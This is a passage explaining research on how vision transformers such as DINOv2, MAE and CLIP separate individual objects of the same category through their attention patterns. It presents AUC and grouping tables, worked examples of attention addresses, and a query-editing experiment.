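Each test pair consists of two patches from one photograph, either on the same labelled object or on two labelled objects of the same category. Recognising that both patches show a zebra therefore doesn't reveal whether they show the same zebra. The distance between the patches is still informative, and on COCO pairs of this kind it gives an AUC of 0.79 on its own.

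The researchers therefore kept equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs at every offset, which is the distance and direction from one patch to the other in rows and columns. For example, if ten same-zebra pairs and four different-zebra pairs have an offset of three rows down and one column right, the test might keep four of each, so that no one could identify the kind of pair from the offset alone. This matching reduces the AUC for distance to chance. It also discards offsets at which only one kind of pair occurs, so the test doesn't cover patches that are farther apart than the length of the longest object in the photograph.

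The researchers scored each pair of patches without training a probe, using quantities that the frozen network already computes: the cosine similarity of the two patch vectors, queries, keys or values; the query–key score; and the attention weight between the patches. For each quantity, they chose the best layer, and where relevant the best head, on 102 labelled photographs from PASCAL VOC. They tested these choices on 101 other VOC photographs and 1,414 from COCO.

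The next table shows the AUC on the new VOC photographs for eight ViT-B networks. SigLIP learns from captions, as CLIP does.

| Network | Patch vectors | Values | Queries | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.644 | 0.627 |
| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.636 | 0.740 | 0.795 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.584 | 0.605 | 0.749 | 0.791 |
| DINOv3 | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.801 | 0.810 |
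| MAE | 0.621 | 0.700 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.648 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
| SigLIP | 0.550 | 0.581 | 0.655 | 0.737 |
| ImageNet labels | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.623 | 0.648 |

The best comparisons involving queries and keys score 0.62 to 0.81, while whole patch vectors score 0.55 to 0.63. Most scores on COCO are somewhat lower, but attention weights still score higher than values in all eight networks.

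The original DINO has object-like CLS maps but the lowest score for attention weights, and MAE has the highest score. The quality of a network's CLS map is therefore a poor guide to whether its patches attend differently to two objects of the same kind.

At the heads that best separate individual objects, the values are better at showing category. The test used pairs of patches from different objects, some of the same category and some not. In an image of two zebras, a patch on the left zebra may therefore attend mostly to places that get little attention from the right zebra's patches, even though patches on both animals would receive similar values.

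The low scores for patch vectors don't mean that the vectors lack this information. A query is a linear projection of the patch vector *h* after normalisation, so, leaving aside constant terms, the dot product of two queries is

$$q_i^\top q_j = h_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_Q\, h_j$$

This has the same form as the quadratic probe's score, with a matrix that the network itself learned. Any difference between two queries must already be present in the patch vectors. Cosine similarity between whole vectors can obscure that difference because it weights all 768 entries equally, while a head's query consists of only 64 combinations of them. The results show which quantities make the separation easy to see, but they can't show that the network stores it only in attention.

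Having more candidates to choose from doesn't explain the difference either. Queries and keys have that advantage over patch vectors, since there are 144 heads but only 12 layers. But values had the same 144 heads to choose from and still scored well below attention weights in every network.

### Where a patch reads from

Two patches on one zebra may attend to the same places without attending to each other. The overlap between two patches' complete attention patterns is a better sign that they belong to the same object than the attention between them. In the selected DINOv2 head, the overlap gives an AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.795 for attention between the patches. Across the eight networks and two datasets, the overlap does better in 14 of 16 comparisons.

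The researchers summarise each pattern by its attention address, the average position from which a patch reads. If $p_j$ is the row and column of patch *j*, and $\tilde A_{ij}$ is patch *i*'s attention to it after dropping CLS and register tokens and rescaling the weights to sum to one, the address is

$$\mu_i = \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\, p_j$$

Take an image of two rows and four columns, with one zebra in the two left columns and another in the two right ones. Suppose that the patch on the left zebra's head gives 20% of its attention to the CLS token, 40% to row 1, column 1, 24% to row 1, column 2, and 16% to row 2, column 2. Dropping the CLS token and dividing by 0.8 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The address is then

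$$\text{row: } 0.5(1) + 0.3(1) + 0.2(2) = 1.2$$

$$\text{column: } 0.5(1) + 0.3(2) + 0.2(2) = 1.5$$

The table adds two more patches from the same image. Positions are in the form (row, column).

| Patch | Attention after rescaling | Address |
|---|---|---|
| Left zebra's head | 0.5 on (1, 1), 0.3 on (1, 2), 0.2 on (2, 2) | (1.2, 1.5) |
| Left zebra's leg | 0.4 on (1, 1), 0.4 on (1, 2), 0.2 on (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.4) |
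| Right zebra's head | 0.5 on (1, 3), 0.3 on (1, 4), 0.2 on (2, 4) | (1.2, 3.5) |

The addresses of the left zebra's head and leg are 0.1 apart, while those of the two zebras' heads are 2.0 apart, so comparing addresses groups the left head with its own leg. But because an address is an average position, a patch that attends half to the left edge of the image and half to the right edge has an address in the middle, where it may not attend at all.

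If attention just stayed close to each patch, nearby patches would have nearby addresses whether or not they shared an object. To test this, the researchers built artificial maps that depend only on distance and have the same average reach as the real ones. As a second control, they replaced each head's attention patterns with its patterns from another photograph, much like the control suggested earlier for the CLS token. Both controls scored between 0.49 and 0.53 in every network, while real addresses scored from 0.62 for the label-trained network to 0.88 for MAE. The real addresses therefore depend on the objects in the current photograph.

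A CLS map shows none of this, because the CLS token has only one query per head for the whole image. Separating two zebras this way requires a different query for each patch, and the attention from those queries is in the other rows of the attention matrix.

### Body parts and identical zebras

If an address belongs to an individual, parts of that individual that look different should share it. The researchers used COCO's marked body joints to label patches as head, torso, arm or leg in 215 photographs that each showed several people. They matched each pair of patches from one person, such as a head and a torso, with a pair showing the same parts from two different people at the same offset. The table shows how well the selected DINOv2 attention head, in layer 10 of 12, distinguished the two kinds of pair, with the whole patch vector for comparison.

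| Quantity compared | Numbers per patch | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole patch vector | 768 | 0.651 |
| Value | 64 | 0.720 |
| Query | 64 | 0.856 |
| Attention address | 2 | 0.935 |
| Complete attention pattern | 196 | 0.945 |

The two coordinates of the address do almost as well as the complete pattern. Similar appearance can't explain this, because the two patches in every pair show different parts of the body.

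In the opposite test, which uses objects that look identical, the researchers pasted two copies of a zebra onto a natural background, using three zebras and three backgrounds. The selected heads of DINOv2 and DINOv3 gave the copies separate addresses in all nine combinations. When one copy moved, its address moved by an average of 4.7 patches in DINOv2 and 4.6 in DINOv3, while the other copy's address moved by only 1.0 and 1.2.

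Both heads are in layer 10 of 12, so some late heads can still keep identical copies apart. In a larger network, however, the quadratic probe increasingly confused Li and colleagues' identical cars in the late layers.

However, identical copies differ only in location, so the address must depend on it. The address works more like a pointer to a region than a name that stays with an animal. This may separate two zebras standing side by side, but could fail when one stands in front of the other and they occupy nearly the same region. The paper shows some touching and overlapping objects with different addresses, but doesn't claim that the head separates every such pair.

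### Redirecting one head

To find out how a patch's query produces its address, the researchers averaged the keys at each grid position over the 102 development photographs. A quadratic function of row and column accounted for 91% of the variation between these average keys, compared with 67% for a linear function. Since attention scores are dot products with keys, each query gives the position (*r*, *c*) a score that depends partly on

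$$F(r,c) = \alpha r + \beta c + \gamma r^2 + \delta c^2 + \epsilon rc$$

The query determines the five coefficients, which the paper calls the query's spatial request. The squared terms allow the score to peak in the middle of the image, whereas a linear score is always highest at an edge.

For example, in a single row of five patches, suppose the score for column $c$ is $4c - c^2$ after the usual scaling. The scores are 3, 4, 3, 0 and −5, and the softmax puts 57% of the attention on column 2. Changing the coefficient of $c$ from 4 to 8 puts 57% on column 4 instead, with no change to the image or the keys.

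Real keys also depend on what the image shows, so the request can't predict attention exactly. In the 215 photographs of people, the request accounted for 62% of the variation in DINOv2's attention addresses.

In each photograph, the researchers then changed the query of a patch on person A just enough to give it the request of a patch on person B. As a control, they made random changes of the same size that left the request unchanged. They measured the patch's attention to B minus its attention to A, which ranges from −1 if all its attention goes to A to +1 if it all goes to B.

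| Change to the query in layer 10 | Edited head | Head in layer 11 | Head in layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.504 | −0.361 | −0.280 |
| Request from person B | +0.222 | −0.251 | −0.242 |
| Random change of equal size | −0.493 | −0.360 | −0.280 |

Replacing the patch's request with B's switched the edited head's preference from A to B, while the random change had almost no effect. The address moved 3.7 patches on average, close to the predicted 3.8, compared with 0.4 for the control. When the replacement request came from another patch on person A, the preference stayed with A, at −0.41, so replacing the request isn't enough by itself to redirect the head to B. Using B's request also reversed the selected head's preference in DINOv2 Large and in six of the other seven ViT-B networks, all except the label-trained one.

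Some of this result follows from arithmetic, because the request is part of the attention score and a large enough change to it must affect where the head attends. The experiment also shows that the request is strong enough to outweigh the rest of the score, and that a real patch on another person supplies a suitable value. It doesn't prove that the request is the only cause, because the edited query also interacts differently with the parts of the keys that the quadratic function leaves out.

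The later heads shifted slightly towards B but still attended more to A. The edit therefore controls where one head attends for one patch, but doesn't give the patch a new identity throughout the network. The researchers also didn't test whether the network's final output changed, which would be necessary to show that the network relies on these addresses to recognise or count objects.

### Grouping all the patches

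The researchers also used the requests to group all the patches in an image. Their clustering method, mean-shift, repeatedly moves each patch's request to the average of those within a fixed radius. Patches whose requests settle at the same point form a group, so the researchers don't have to specify the number of objects in advance. They tested the method on 1,587 COCO photographs, each containing at least two objects of the same category.

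The main score is the adjusted Rand index. The ordinary Rand index, *RI*, is the share of patch pairs on which two groupings agree about whether the patches belong together. The adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\operatorname{ARI} = \frac{RI - E[RI]}{1 - E[RI]}$$

A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. Suppose two zebras cover four patches each. Putting all eight patches in one group scores 0 because it doesn't separate the animals. If only one patch is grouped with the wrong zebra, the grouping agrees with the correct one on 21 of the 28 pairs of patches. That makes *RI* 0.75, while chance agreement is 0.505, so the adjusted score is 0.49. The misplaced patch lowers the score by about half because the grouping is wrong on all seven pairs that include it.

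The next table shows this index for labelled foreground patches only. The mask score also penalises groups that extend into the background. SPOT is a slot-based model trained on COCO, and the other rows use DINOv2 Base.

| Grouping based on | Adjusted Rand index | Mask score |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial requests | 0.615 | 0.429 |
| Complete attention patterns | 0.649 | 0.403 |
| Final patch tokens | 0.289 | 0.317 |
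| Final patch tokens and position | 0.403 | 0.375 |
| Position alone | 0.325 | 0.229 |
| SPOT | 0.356 | 0.288 |

Spatial requests score more than twice as high as the final patch tokens, and adding positions to the tokens closes only about a third of the gap. The comparison with SPOT is less fair because SPOT uses features from the original DINO. Requests from that model score 0.398, which is a much smaller lead over SPOT.

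The index also ignores the background, so a group that covers one zebra and half of the grass can still get a perfect score. The masks from spatial requests have imperfect outlines, and the background breaks into several groups. On all 5,000 COCO validation photographs, with SPOT's own evaluation code, SPOT had better object masks (0.349 against 0.300). These heads are therefore better at telling individuals apart than at outlining them.

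The method also isn't fully unsupervised, because the researchers used labelled photographs to choose the head and the clustering radius. The choice of head was stable for DINOv2, where the same head performed best in all 1,000 random re-splits of the VOC photographs. In the label-trained network, the chosen head performed best in only 8% of re-splits. Most heads in these networks separate individuals less well than the selected ones, so the results show what particular heads can do, not what attention does in general.

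### Why is MAE weak in one test and strong in another?

MAE's results seem to conflict. In the probe study by Li and colleagues, MAE Large barely beat the baseline. Singal obtained an AUC of 0.54 for MAE, close to chance, compared with 0.85 for CLIP. But in *Objects as Addresses*, MAE Base has the highest score for attention weights, and grouping by its requests scores 0.617, about the same as DINOv2.

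Different versions of the probe study disagree about MAE's score. In one version, Li and colleagues report 82.9% for MAE and 76.3% for the label-trained network. The conference paper gives 76.3% as MAE's score, and the abstract that Li and colleagues revised in January 2026 also calls MAE markedly weaker. Singal's result agrees with the later version, so MAE's low score in this kind of test is probably not a labelling mistake.

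The choice of pairs is a likely explanation. Scores in the probe study depend mostly on recognising categories, and the cluster test in *Teaching Matters* showed that MAE's patch tokens are poor for this. That weakness matters much less when every pair comes from one category. MAE also did best on Tartaglini and Lepori's identical blobs, so the quadratic probe itself can work on MAE's patch vectors.

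The tests also examine different quantities. Grouping MAE's final patch tokens scores 0.177, while grouping its requests scores 0.617. A suitable projection of MAE's patch vectors separates individuals well, but the similarity of the final tokens alone would suggest that MAE hardly separates them.

Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Features for Learning Unsupervised Instance Segmentation*, Engstler, Melas-Kyriazi and Rupprecht (2023) clustered the final-layer keys of several networks and compared the clusters with objects outlined by hand. The table shows average recall (%), a measure of how many objects had a matching cluster, by the number of objects of the same category in the photograph.

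| Objects of the same category | COCO, MAE | COCO, DINO | VOC, MAE | VOC, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 21.0 | 31.7 | 38.3 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 18.1 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 4.7 |

DINO is better at finding a single object, but MAE is better when there are two or three objects of the same kind. Engstler and colleagues suggest that MAE's features tend to divide an image by location, while DINO's divide it into meaningful parts. They didn't match pairs for distance, so MAE's advantage could have come from position alone. The matched test makes that less likely, because MAE's attention still separates individuals when every offset is balanced, and its addresses perform at chance when taken from another photograph.

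The choice of pairs may not explain everything. Nearness was still a clue in Singal's test, so a probe that could read positions from MAE's vectors should have scored well above 0.54 without recognising any objects. Singal tested only one layer with one probe, and another layer might have done better. If Li and colleagues divided the photographs into separate crops for MAE, as they did for CLIP, patches in different parts of a photograph could have received the same position embedding. That would particularly hurt a network that separates objects by location.

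The studies also differ in model size, with both low scores coming from MAE Large and both high scores from MAE Base. Training the quadratic probe on matched pairs, with whole photographs and both sizes of MAE, would show whether the pairs, the cropping or the model size causes the difference in scores.
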